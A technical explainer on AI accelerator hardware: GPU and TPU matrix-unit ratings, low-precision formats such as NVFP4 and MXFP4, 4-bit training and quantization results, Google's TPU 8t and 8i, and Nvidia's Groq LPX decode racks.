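Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* lists the ordinary 32-bit rates of its last three generations. Setting these beside the matrix ratings shows where the added arithmetic went (all in trillions of operations per second, without skipping zeros):

| | V100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary units, 32-bit | 15.7 | 67 | 80 | 130 |
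| Tensor cores, 16-bit | 125 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Tensor cores, 8-bit | none | 1,980 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| 16-bit matrix rate ÷ ordinary rate | 8 | 15 | 28 | 31 |
| 8-bit matrix rate ÷ ordinary rate | | 30 | 56 | 135 |

From the V100 to Rubin, the ordinary rate grew about 8-fold and the 16-bit matrix rate grew 32-fold. Nvidia rates Rubin at 35,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, 269 times its ordinary rate. A program that can't use the tensor cores gets less than 1% of Rubin's advertised 8-bit speed.

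The change has also affected scientific computing. Simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia's rating for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic is slightly lower for Rubin (33 trillion operations per second) than for Hopper (34 trillion). Hopper had special hardware for 64-bit matrix products, but for Blackwell and Rubin, Nvidia relies on emulation. Software splits each number into several low-precision pieces, multiplies the pieces in separate passes on the tensor cores and adds up the results. Nvidia rates Rubin at 200 trillion 64-bit matrix operations per second with this method, three times Hopper's rate. Emulation does little for simulations with little matrix multiplication, whose speed depends on the ordinary arithmetic units and the memory.

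### GPUs and fixed arrays

GPUs and TPUs now both get most of their speed from matrix units, and they differ mainly in the hardware and scheduling around those units. A TPU has a few large systolic arrays, and software plans their work in advance. A GPU has many cores that run separate programs, and each core selects the next warp to run during execution.

The case for fixed arrays is that their simple control uses little chip area and energy and makes timing predictable. The energy saving is limited, because instructions account for at most about a fifth of the energy a GPU uses for matrix operations, by Dally's estimate. The TPU has a somewhat clearer advantage in utilisation, since TPUs come closer to their rated peak than the H100 and B200 do, at least by the Google engineers' figures in How To Scale Your Model.

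Timing varies less on recent GPUs than one would expect from the argument. In Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's tests of a language model, the slowest 1% of runs on the B200 took at least 12 to 14% longer than the median, compared with 23 to 38% on the H200. They did not test a TPU. Timing would also vary more in a service with many users than in a controlled experiment.

The case for GPUs is based on their flexibility and on CUDA. Researchers who invent a new kind of layer can usually write a CUDA program to run it on a card they already own. Zadouri and colleagues could make up for the B200's slow exponential unit only because they could program its ordinary multipliers to compute exponentials too. TPUs can also run new functions on their vector units, but Google does not sell TPUs as cards for home computers, so fewer people learn to program them.

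CUDA's advantage is weaker for the fastest code than for ordinary programs. Hopper's matrix instructions don't work on Blackwell, so anyone who had tuned a program around them had to rewrite it, though Nvidia says that code optimised for Blackwell will run on Rubin without changes. Most users avoid this work by calling Nvidia's libraries, which Nvidia rewrites for them. Outside experts also contribute. *FlashAttention-4* describes how they had to redesign FlashAttention for Blackwell. A rival chip therefore needs comparable libraries and people to maintain them, as well as a good matrix unit.

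GPU and TPU hardware has become more alike. Blackwell's tensor memory does the same job as the accumulators in Google's first TPU, and totals 37 MiB across the chip's 148 cores, compared with 4 MiB in that TPU. A single Blackwell thread can start a large matrix operation and leave it to run, much as one TPU instruction does. Blackwell's larger tiles also waste more work on matrices that don't fit them, as large TPU arrays do. The designs still differ in how finely they divide their arithmetic. A 256-by-256 TPU array does as many multiply-accumulate operations per clock cycle as 16 Blackwell cores, but those cores could work on 16 unrelated matrix products instead of one.

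Independent comparisons of speed are scarce. The best known is MLPerf, a set of benchmarks in which companies train the same models to the same accuracy and report how long it took. Google's *TPU v4* paper used it to compare systems of similar size, and found that the TPU v4 was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 and that the A100 used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. Even by Google's figures, the fixed array's lead over a GPU with tensor cores was far smaller than the first TPU's 15-fold lead over a GPU without them.

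In the training round of November 2025, Nvidia reported the fastest time in all seven tests and was the only company to enter every one. This supports the claim that GPUs can handle a wide range of models well. It is much weaker evidence of which chip is better, because companies choose which tests to enter and how many chips to use, and a time set by thousands of GPUs does not measure work per chip, per joule or per dollar.

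## How few bits can the numbers have?

Current chips can multiply numbers as short as 4 bits. Large language models can run, and be trained, mostly in that format with some precautions in software. Small models lose more accuracy than large ones, and accuracy can fall sharply below 4 bits.

Narrow numbers help in two ways. First, they need smaller multipliers. Multiplying two whole numbers of b bits takes b × b one-bit products, so halving the width cuts the work to about a quarter. On Horowitz's figures, a 32-bit multiplication takes about 15 times the energy of an 8-bit one, close to the 16 times expected from this rule. Floating-point multipliers also need circuits for shifting and rounding. In the 2017 TPU paper, Jouppi and colleagues cite figures in which an 8-bit whole-number multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point one. For addition,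 the whole-number circuit uses a thirteenth of the energy and a thirty-eighth of the area.

The second is that less data moves. Cutting the weights from 16 bits to 4 raises the decode ceiling fourfold.

Weight-only quantization reduces memory traffic without making the multipliers smaller. The chip stores the weights in 4 bits and expands them to 16 just before multiplying. This suits decode with one user, where memory is the limit. Smaller multipliers require the inputs to each layer to have few bits too, which is harder to achieve.

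### Sign, exponent and mantissa

INT8, the usual 8-bit whole-number format, has evenly spaced values from −128 to 127. Floating-point formats have closely spaced values near zero and widely spaced ones further out. Each number has one sign bit, some exponent bits and some mantissa bits, which together give

$$\pm(1 + \text{mantissa}) \times 2^{\text{exponent}}$$

where the mantissa is a fraction between 0 and 1. The number 6, for example, is (1 + 0.5) × 2². Extra exponent bits widen the range, and extra mantissa bits make the steps finer.

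| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Main use in neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Most training until about 2017, and running sums since then |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | Training and inference on GPUs with tensor cores, from 2017 |
| bfloat16 (BF16) | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Training on TPUs from 2017, later on GPUs too |
| INT8 | whole number | 127 | Inference, from the first TPU in 2015 |
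| FP8 | 1, 4, 3 or 1, 5, 2 | 448 or 57,344 | Inference and some training, on Nvidia GPUs from 2022 |
| FP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | Inference on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs from 2024, and some large training runs by 2026 |

Training needs more range than inference because the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, can be tiny. The smallest positive number in FP16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so many gradients would round to zero. Programs that train in FP16 therefore multiply the error by a large constant and divide the gradients by it later. BF16 avoids this because it has as many exponent bits as FP32. Its steps between 1 and 2 are coarser than FP16's (1/128 compared with 1/1,024), but its multiplier circuit is smaller.

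Training also adds many small changes to the weights. Adding 0.001 to a BF16 weight of 1 leaves it at 1, however often the program repeats the step. Training programs therefore usually keep a master copy of the weights in FP32 and make narrower copies for the matrix products.

### Sharing a scale

FP4's two exponent bits have four settings, and its mantissa bit gives two values for each, so FP4 can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Rounding 0.9, −0.2, 0.05 and 0.6 directly to FP4 gives 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, so two of the four become zero.

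Block scaling makes better use of the eight magnitudes. A group of neighbouring numbers shares one scale, chosen so that the largest number in the group lands on 6. Here the scale is 0.9 / 6 = 0.15:

| Original number | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 0.15 | 6 | −1.33 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Nearest FP4 value | 6 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Multiplied by 0.15 | 0.9 | −0.225 | 0.075 | 0.6 |

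The scales add little arithmetic. The matrix unit multiplies the FP4 values, sums the products for the whole block, then multiplies that sum by the two blocks' scales. It keeps the running total in FP32.

Two block formats are in common use. MXFP4, an open standard that AMD and Nvidia chips both support, has one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 has one for every 16:

$$\text{MXFP4: } 4 + \tfrac{8}{32} = 4.25 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{NVFP4: } 4 + \tfrac{8}{16} = 4.5 \text{ bits}$$

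NVFP4 also has one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix, which adds almost nothing per number. The block scales increase the size of a model with 8 billion weights from 4 GB to 4.5 GB.

The formats also differ in which scales they allow. NVFP4 stores the block scale in FP8, so the scale is usually within about 6% of the ideal. MXFP4 allows only powers of two. For the four numbers above, the standard rule picks 0.125. Dividing 0.9 by 0.125 gives 7.2, which exceeds FP4's maximum of 6, so 0.9 is decoded as 0.75. A scale of 0.25, the next power of two, rounds 0.9 to 1 and 0.05 to zero.

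Outliers, values much larger than their neighbours, make the other numbers in a block less accurate in either format. If the block also contained a 9, the ideal scale would rise to 1.5. The 0.9 and the 0.6 would both become 0.75, and the two smaller numbers would become zero. Outliers occur in real models, and *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) cites layer inputs up to 100 times the average. Smaller blocks limit the loss of accuracy because fewer numbers share a scale with the outlier.

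*Characterizing the Impact of NVFP4 Quantization for Low-Power Edge AI Deployment* (2026) found that unscaled FP4 inputs made accuracy collapse in most of the models tested. Even after both versions had extra training to adapt, NVFP4, which uses scales, was 29 percentage points more accurate than unscaled FP4 on MobileNetV3, an image-recognition network designed for phones, and 47 points more accurate on its successor.

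### Training in 4 bits

Nvidia tested 4-bit training in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). It trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 1% worse in NVFP4 for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% worse at the end. Test scores were mixed:

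| | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

With one run per format, differences of two or three points in either direction could be chance, though both programming scores fell.

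The model did not train entirely in 4 bits. About 16% of its linear layers, most of them near the end of the network, stayed in BF16. Attention scores, softmax and normalisation also kept their higher precision. Three further techniques made the 4-bit layers work, and removing any one of them made the loss worse:

- Stochastic rounding keeps small gradients from always disappearing. Ordinary rounding turns a scaled gradient of 0.1 into 0 every time. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and into 0 otherwise, so the average is right.
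- A Hadamard transform spreads outliers over their neighbours by adding and subtracting the numbers in a group. It can turn 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4. Applying it to both matrices leaves their product unchanged, apart from rounding.
- Square blocks of 16 by 16 weights share one scale. The backward pass reads the weight matrix by columns instead of rows, so with ordinary blocks the same weight would round differently in the two passes.

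The block format also mattered. When a model with 8 billion weights was trained on 1 trillion tokens, its loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more training tokens to match NVFP4's loss, which would use up much of the time saved by 4-bit arithmetic.

Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) added a correction for outliers that cut the loss gap with BF16 from 0.94% to 0.59% in models of up to 7 billion weights. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several methods and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each. The final gap was just under 1.2% for a model with 8 billion weights and 0.81% for a mixture of experts with 30 billion.

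The last 15% of the layers still had to stay in BF16. With every layer of the 8-billion-weight model in NVFP4, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Smaller models in earlier work had trained without any high-precision layers, but on far fewer tokens. The ranking of the methods also took more than 150 billion tokens to settle, and weaker methods often looked better at first. Short experiments are therefore a poor guide to whether a 4-bit method will work in a large run.

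The largest test so far is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an Nvidia model with 550 billion weights, of which it uses 55 billion per token. Nvidia trained it in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens, again with the last 15% of the network and several other parts in higher precision. A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia took copies of the model at three points, continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the loss with that of the main run. The gap averaged less than 0.4%. This comparison measures how much the loss improves soon after a switch to BF16, but not how good the model would have been with BF16 from the start. Nvidia sells the chips that this method needs, but it also published the training recipe and the model, so others can check much of the work.

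### Quantizing a finished model

Most people who run 4-bit models download one that its developers trained in 16 bits and someone later quantized. Egiazarian and colleagues did this to Llama 3.1 8B, using the same width for weights and layer inputs. They simulated each format in software and averaged the scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and language:

| Format | Simple rounding | Best method tested |
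|---|---|---|
| FP16 (original) | 78.93 | |
| INT8 | 78.73 | 78.73 |
| FP8 | 78.65 | 78.65 |
| INT4, in blocks of 32 | 73.11 | 74.75 |
| NVFP4 | 74.73 | 75.84 |
| MXFP4 | 69.32 | 73.65 |

Rounding to eight bits barely lowers scores, but rounding to four bits lowers them by at least three points in every format. At four bits, the block scales matter more than the choice between whole numbers and floating point. INT4, with 16-bit scales that bring it to 4.5 bits per number, beat MXFP4. The better methods reduce the loss by adjusting the numbers before or during rounding. GPTQ, for example, rounds one column of weights at a time and changes the remaining columns to compensate for the error.

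The best method differs between formats. Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, tested many combinations on six models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. Hadamard transforms on blocks of 32 raised MXFP4's average accuracy by 1.17 points but lowered NVFP4's by 0.45, probably because NVFP4 already stores the largest number in each block almost as precisely as FP8 would, and mixing it with its neighbours loses that advantage. With the best combination for each format, NVFP4 did better on four models and MXFP4 on two. The results slightly favour NVFP4 even though the researchers work for AMD, whose chips support MXFP4.

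With 6-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.7% on GSM8K, compared with 79.6% with everything in MXFP4 and 85.4% in BF16. This combination keeps the memory savings for the weights, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, so on those chips it runs at half the 4-bit speed.

Large models lose less when quantized. Egiazarian and colleagues found that they kept up to 98 or 99% of their original score. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports on an Nvidia model with 120 billion weights that was quantized and then trained further to imitate its BF16 version. Across 36 benchmarks, the released NVFP4 version kept a median of 99.62% of the BF16 score.

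Large losses on particular tests may not show in the median. On MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge in many languages, the score fell from 76.9 to 73.8. Trial versions of the model also lost about 3 points on a test, not included in the median, that involves telling similar passages apart in texts of 128,000 tokens. The people most likely to notice a difference with the 4-bit version are therefore those who work in languages other than English or search long documents.

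### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so small errors have more chances to affect the result. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on mathematics, science and programming. With a good quantization method, using 8 bits for both weights and inputs reduced accuracy hardly at all, and using 4 bits for the weights alone reduced it by about 1%. The losses were up to four times as large on hard competition problems as on school mathematics.

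A quantized model can also keep its accuracy but take longer to answer, because it writes more working first. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compared the length of this working before and after weight-only quantization. For a model with 4 billion weights, the four better 4-bit methods lengthened it by 5 to 12% on average, and simple rounding by 43%. At 3 bits, the increase ranged from 25% to 292%. On one set of tests, the 4-bit model took 292 seconds and the BF16 model 285, even though the 4-bit software produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

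Liu and colleagues had found that answers did not get longer when the loss of accuracy was small. Both groups saw longer answers with aggressive quantization, so they disagree mostly about mild cases. Lian and colleagues used at most 100 questions per test, so some of the smaller increases they found may be due to chance.

At 3 bits, a model can lose much of its accuracy. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) quantized the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model to 3 bits with AWQ, a common method that protects the most important weights. The model's score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its reasoning grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. With GPTQ, another quantization method, it scored 71.6% at 3 bits. A model with 14 billion weights lost only about 4% of its accuracy on average with AWQ.

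In 139 of the small model's 265 wrong answers, its working reached the right answer but went on to a different one. Quantization changed the model's word choices most where it was already uncertain, and made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" more likely. Lowering the probability of 50 such words shortened the working by 12 to 23% on average without reducing overall accuracy. Part of the accuracy lost at 3 bits therefore comes from the model failing to stop at the right answer, and software can reduce this problem with little extra computation.

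A model labelled "2-bit" can take up more than 2 bits per weight, because the label may leave out data such as lookup tables. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) tested a 30-billion-weight reasoning model on 40 mathematics problems and reported 65% accuracy for the 4-bit version and 50% for the "2-bit" version. Lookup tables brought the "2-bit" version to 7.23 bits per weight, which made it larger than the 4-bit version.

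### How to read a peak rating

Nvidia gives the same Rubin GPU several peak speeds:

| Format | Rating (petaflops) | Compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 4 | 1× |
| FP8, dense | 17.5 | 4.4× |
| NVFP4, dense | 35 | 8.8× |
| NVFP4, sparse | 50 | 12.5× |

A dense rating counts every multiplication in the matrix product. A sparse rating assumes that some of the numbers are zero and that the chip can skip multiplying by them, but counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. In the form Nvidia introduced in 2020, at least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions, picks out the matching inputs and does half the multiplications, which doubles the rating. Rubin's sparse rating is only 1.43 times its dense one, and Nvidia does not state in its specification which pattern of zeros the sparse rating assumes.

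Trained models rarely have zeros in a convenient pattern. Creating one requires removing weights and usually retraining the model to recover the lost accuracy, so the dense rating is the relevant one for an ordinary model.

Changes of format can make progress between generations look much faster than it is. Rubin's 50 petaflops is about 50 times the H100's 0.99 for dense 16-bit matrices, but only a factor of 4 comes from faster 16-bit arithmetic. Going from 16 to 4 bits adds a factor of 8.75, which benefits only work that can use the narrower numbers. The remaining factor of 1.43 comes from counting operations on zeros that the chip skips.

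Even then, a complete program speeds up by less than the hardware's rating. Egiazarian and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 3.6 times for a single 4-bit layer on a B200, where the hardware limit was 4, but at most 2.2 times for a whole model with 70 billion weights. Nvidia reports 2.43 times for its 120-billion-weight model in a test that imitates a long session with a software agent. In training, the layers that stay in BF16 also limit the speedup. If they account for 15% of the multiplication, Rubin's 8.75-fold advantage in 4-bit arithmetic shrinks to 4-fold, before counting softmax or memory.

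The same problems affect comparisons between makers. In 4-bit arithmetic, Rubin appears to be five times as fast as Google's TPU 8i by Rubin's sparse rating but only 3.5 times as fast by its dense rating, assuming that Google's figure is dense. For decode, where bandwidth matters more, Rubin leads by only a factor of 2.2.

TOPS figures for phones and laptops may differ in even more ways. One maker may quote INT8 and another a 4-bit format, which can double the number for the same circuitry. Counting skipped zeros can double it again, so a chip that does 45 trillion dense INT8 operations per second could be labelled 180 TOPS. Some makers count only the NPU, while others add the GPU and CPU, although programs rarely keep all three busy at once. The figure may also be based on a clock speed that a thin device can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. A threshold such as the 40 TOPS that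 Microsoft requires for some laptops is useful for comparison only if makers count every chip's operations in the same way.

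## Why are training chips and inference chips growing apart?

Training and decode strain different parts of a machine. Training keeps thousands of chips busy with large matrix products and moves large blocks of data between them. Decode needs little arithmetic per byte read from memory, but many small messages must cross the network before each token is ready. Chip makers long used similar hardware for both, but in March 2026 Nvidia added a chip for decode to its GPU systems, and in April Google announced one TPU for training and another for inference.

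### What training asks of thousands of chips

Training needs a lot of memory. If a 64-layer model kept all its intermediate results, estimated earlier at 84 terabytes, they alone would fill the memory of about 400 of Google's 2025 chips.

The chips also have to apply the same update to every copy of the weights. In data-parallel training, each chip or group of chips has a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. This gives each copy different gradients, so the chips average the gradients before changing any weights. They usually do this by passing partial sums around a ring, and each chip sends about twice as much data as the gradients take up, however many chips there are.

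For a model with 8 billion weights and 16-bit gradients, each chip sends about 32 GB per training step to average its gradients with those of the other chips. Google's Ironwood TPU has six links of 100 GB/s each, so this exchange takes at least 53 milliseconds. With 4 million tokens per step, the arithmetic takes 325 milliseconds on 256 Ironwoods at their rated 16-bit speed, but only 9 milliseconds on 9,216. Adding chips shortens the arithmetic but not the exchange. Engineers therefore use bigger batches, overlap the exchange with the backward pass, or divide the model among the chips so that each one averages fewer gradients.

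Because the chips work in step, one failure can stop them all. A full Ironwood system has 2,304 host computers, one for every four TPUs. If each host worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all the hosts would be working at once only 10% of the time. Training programs save their state regularly so they can restart after a failure. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 model, trained on several systems of 8,960 chips, made useful progress 93% of the time.

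A faulty chip can also give wrong results without stopping. Ironwood looks for such faults by repeating a random sample of its vector calculations on other circuits during idle moments.

### From TPU v2 to Ironwood

The first TPU did only inference. TPU v2, which entered service in 2017, could also train, and had HBM and direct links to other TPUs. Google calls a full set of linked chips a pod. Jouppi and colleagues give these figures for the training generations:

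| | TPU v2 (2017) | TPU v3 | TPU v4 | TPU v5p | Ironwood (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 |
| HBM per chip (GiB) | 16 | 32 | 32 | 96 | 192 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 700 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 |
| HBM per pod (TB) | 4 | 33 | 131 | 851 | 1,769 |

Arithmetic throughput per chip grew 50-fold, while memory bandwidth grew about tenfold. This suits training better than decode, because training uses large batches that reuse each weight many times.

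The chips in a pod form a torus, a grid whose rows and columns wrap around at the edges. TPU v2 and v3 used a two-dimensional torus with four links per chip, and later training TPUs use a three-dimensional torus with six. Since TPU v4, Google has connected blocks of 64 chips through optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light between fibres. An operator can replace a failed block with any spare without moving cables. An Ironwood pod has 144 blocks, so it can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and keep 16 blocks in reserve.

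Google had made separate TPU versions for different jobs before 2026. The fifth generation had the cheaper v5e and the faster v5p, and Google designed the sixth, Trillium, mainly for inference. But Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that no GPU or TPU had been designed solely for language-model inference. Inference versions were usually training designs with fewer or smaller chips.

### TPU 8t and TPU 8i

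Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, says the company foresaw the growth in inference several years ago and decided that two chips would serve customers better than one. Gupta and Mugazambi list the differences:

| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB |
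| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips per pod | 9,600 | up to 1,024 active |
| Network | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Special engines | SparseCore, LLM Decoder Engine | Collectives Acceleration Engine |

The 8i has about 1.6 times the bandwidth and 3.7 times the SRAM of the 8t per unit of peak arithmetic. The 8t even has 11% less bandwidth than Ironwood. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), when Google presented the chips at a conference in August, most of the people who guessed which one was for inference correctly picked the larger chip, which has more memory.

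The special engines handle work that a systolic array does badly. SparseCores fetch scattered entries from large tables, which recommendation systems need, and help move data between chips. The 8i replaces them with an engine that adds up partial results from different cores. This engine sits next to the network connections, so the partial results do not have to travel to the main processor or HBM first. Google says this cuts the delay on the chip to as little as a fifth.

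The benefit of the extra SRAM may be narrow. *Coco* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for chip designers, simulated the change from 128 MB to 384 MB. The larger SRAM helped only mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 64 experts, and only when the service had to respond within two seconds. In those cases, the chip could load experts into SRAM before it needed them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer, which is outside that range. Google's stated reason for the larger SRAM is to keep more of the KV cache on the chip, and the simulation does not rule out a gain from that.

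Google's headline figure for training also needs adjusting, because it compares ratings at different precisions. Vahdat says an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing performance of its predecessor, Ironwood. The 8t pod is rated at 121 exaflops with 4-bit numbers, and the Ironwood pod at 42.5 with 8-bit numbers (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). If 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed, as Gupta and Mugazambi say, the 8t pod is about 1.4 times as fast at equal precision.

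Google also recommends the 8i, its inference chip, for post-training, in which a model often generates large numbers of answers and learns from their scores. Generating those answers is decode, so part of training now resembles inference.

### Sixteen hops or seven

A message in a torus passes from chip to chip until it reaches its destination, and each step is a hop. In a ring of eight chips, the farthest chip is four hops away, because the message can go either way round. For 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus, the longest route is therefore

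$$\tfrac{8}{2} + \tfrac{8}{2} + \tfrac{16}{2} = 16 \text{ hops}$$

Boardfly, the 8i's network, has three levels. Four chips on a board form a ring. Eight boards, each directly connected to the others, form a group. Up to 36 groups then connect through optical switches, giving 4 × 8 × 36 = 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. Each board has 16 outside links and uses 11 of them within its group. The remaining five give the group 40 links, enough to connect it directly to each of the other 35. A message travels over one long link and a few short ones, and Google puts the longest route at seven hops.

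The torus works well for averaging gradients because chips mostly exchange large blocks of data with their neighbours. Vahdat told ITPro that Google's usual layout supported throughput and bandwidth but not low latency (*Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, 2026).

A mixture-of-experts model sends small messages all over the network. In DeepSeek-V3, each token goes to eight experts in a layer, which may be on eight different chips. The next layer can't start until all their results come back, so it has to wait for the slowest message. The model has 58 such layers, each with a trip out and a trip back, so every token makes 116 network crossings in sequence. Assuming half a microsecond per hop, the longest routes would add 0.93 milliseconds per token on the torus and 0.41 on Boardfly. A service that gives each user 1,000 tokens per second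 has one millisecond in total to produce each token.

*LIMINAL* (2025), a theoretical study of the limits of decode, reached a similar conclusion before Google announced Boardfly. It found that groups of 64 to 128 chips can exploit very fast memory only if they combine their results in less than a microsecond.

Hops account for only part of the delay. Google reports up to 50% lower latency for communication-heavy work, somewhat less than the 56% reduction in the longest route. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, mention unpublished tests in which small messages between experts often took less time on a TPU torus than through Nvidia's switches, which need only one hop.

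### Nvidia adds a chip for decode

Nvidia addresses slow decode with the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 language processing units (LPUs). It licensed these SRAM-based chips from Groq in December 2025, and also hired most of Groq's engineers. Each chip has 500 MB of SRAM, so a rack has 128 GB. That is less than half the HBM of a single Rubin GPU, but the rack can read its SRAM about 2,000 times as fast as the GPU can read its HBM.

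An LPU has no caches and makes no scheduling decisions while it runs. Before the program starts, the compiler decides on which clock tick each LPU will calculate, send or receive each piece of data. Peddie, in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, explains the advantage with a simple formula:

$$\text{transfer time} = A + \frac{N}{B}$$

Here A is the fixed delay before the first bit arrives, N is the amount of data and B is the bandwidth. The LPUs exchange data in pieces of 320 bytes, which take 23 nanoseconds on one 112-gigabit link. If the chips needed a microsecond to arrange each transfer, A would make up nearly 98% of the total time, and a faster link would hardly help. The LPUs avoid this delay because their transfers follow a fixed timetable.

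For large models, Nvidia divides decode between GPUs and LPUs:

1. The GPUs process the prompt and store its KV cache in HBM.
2. For each new token, the GPUs calculate the attention part of a layer, using the cache.
3. They send the result to the LPUs, which run the feed-forward part, including any experts, with weights from SRAM.
4. The LPUs send their result back to the GPUs for the next layer.

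The KV cache grows with every token and every user, so it is hard to fit in a small memory. For Llama 3 8B, the cache for one text of 128,000 tokens would fill 34 LPUs, while the model's weights at 8 bits would fill 16.

Nvidia also proposes simpler arrangements, in which the LPUs either do all of decode for a smaller model or run the small model in speculative decoding while the GPUs run the large one.

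### How many LPUs does a large model need?

The table counts only weights, at 8 bits each, and assumes that all of them have to fit in SRAM:

| Model | Weights | LPUs | Full racks | Rubin GPUs with enough HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 GB | 62 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 GB | 1,342 | 6 | 3 |
| A model with 2 trillion weights | 2,000 GB | 4,000 | 16 | 7 |

Using a mixture of experts doesn't reduce the number of LPUs needed, because they have to store all the experts. An LPX rack also has several terabytes of ordinary DRAM, but reading weights from it for every token would lose most of the speed gained from SRAM. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) questions whether the racks are meant for trillion-weight models, and suggests that models of about 70 billion weights may be enough for writing code. A planned successor will support 4-bit numbers,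 which would halve the number of chips needed for the same model.

Using that many chips is worthwhile only if enough users want very fast answers. According to More Than Moore, Nvidia's chief executive said LPUs could make up up to 25% of an installation, so even Nvidia expects GPUs to do most of the computing.

### What outsiders have measured

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, measured the speed of Gemma 4 31B on an LPX system that Nvidia ran in its own data centre. The system generated 3,431 tokens per second for one user with 100,000 tokens of input, and 3,382 with 10,000. At either speed, generating a 5,000-token answer would take about 1.5 seconds.

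Nvidia's claim that this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative is weaker. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that the test used a private, pre-release system, while the rivals' figures came from live public services. A busy service shares its chips among customers, so it may be slower than the same hardware with one user.

The result also shows that little of the remaining delay comes from memory. An LPU can read its entire SRAM in 3.3 microseconds, but each token took 291 microseconds. If all the chips could work at once, reading the weights would take about 1% of that time. Much of the rest is probably spent running the layers in order and combining results between chips. Making SRAM even faster would therefore help much less than reducing these other delays.

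Giving one user high speed also reduces total output. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that one rack can decode 11,000 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B. If that is the rack's total output, it could serve only about three users simultaneously at the speed Artificial Analysis measured. Nvidia's curves show total efficiency falling as LPUs take over more of the work, and GPUs remain better when users can wait.

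Nvidia's best-known claim for the LPX, up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt, is a projection. It assumes a model with 2 trillion weights, an input of 400,000 tokens and an output of 400 tokens per second for each user. It compares Rubin GPUs with LPUs to the older GB200 system without them, so it includes the improvement from one GPU generation to the next. Nvidia also estimates that Rubin alone could earn up to five times as much revenue per megawatt as the GB200, and up to ten times as much with LPUs, so adding the LPUs would roughly double the revenue per megawatt.

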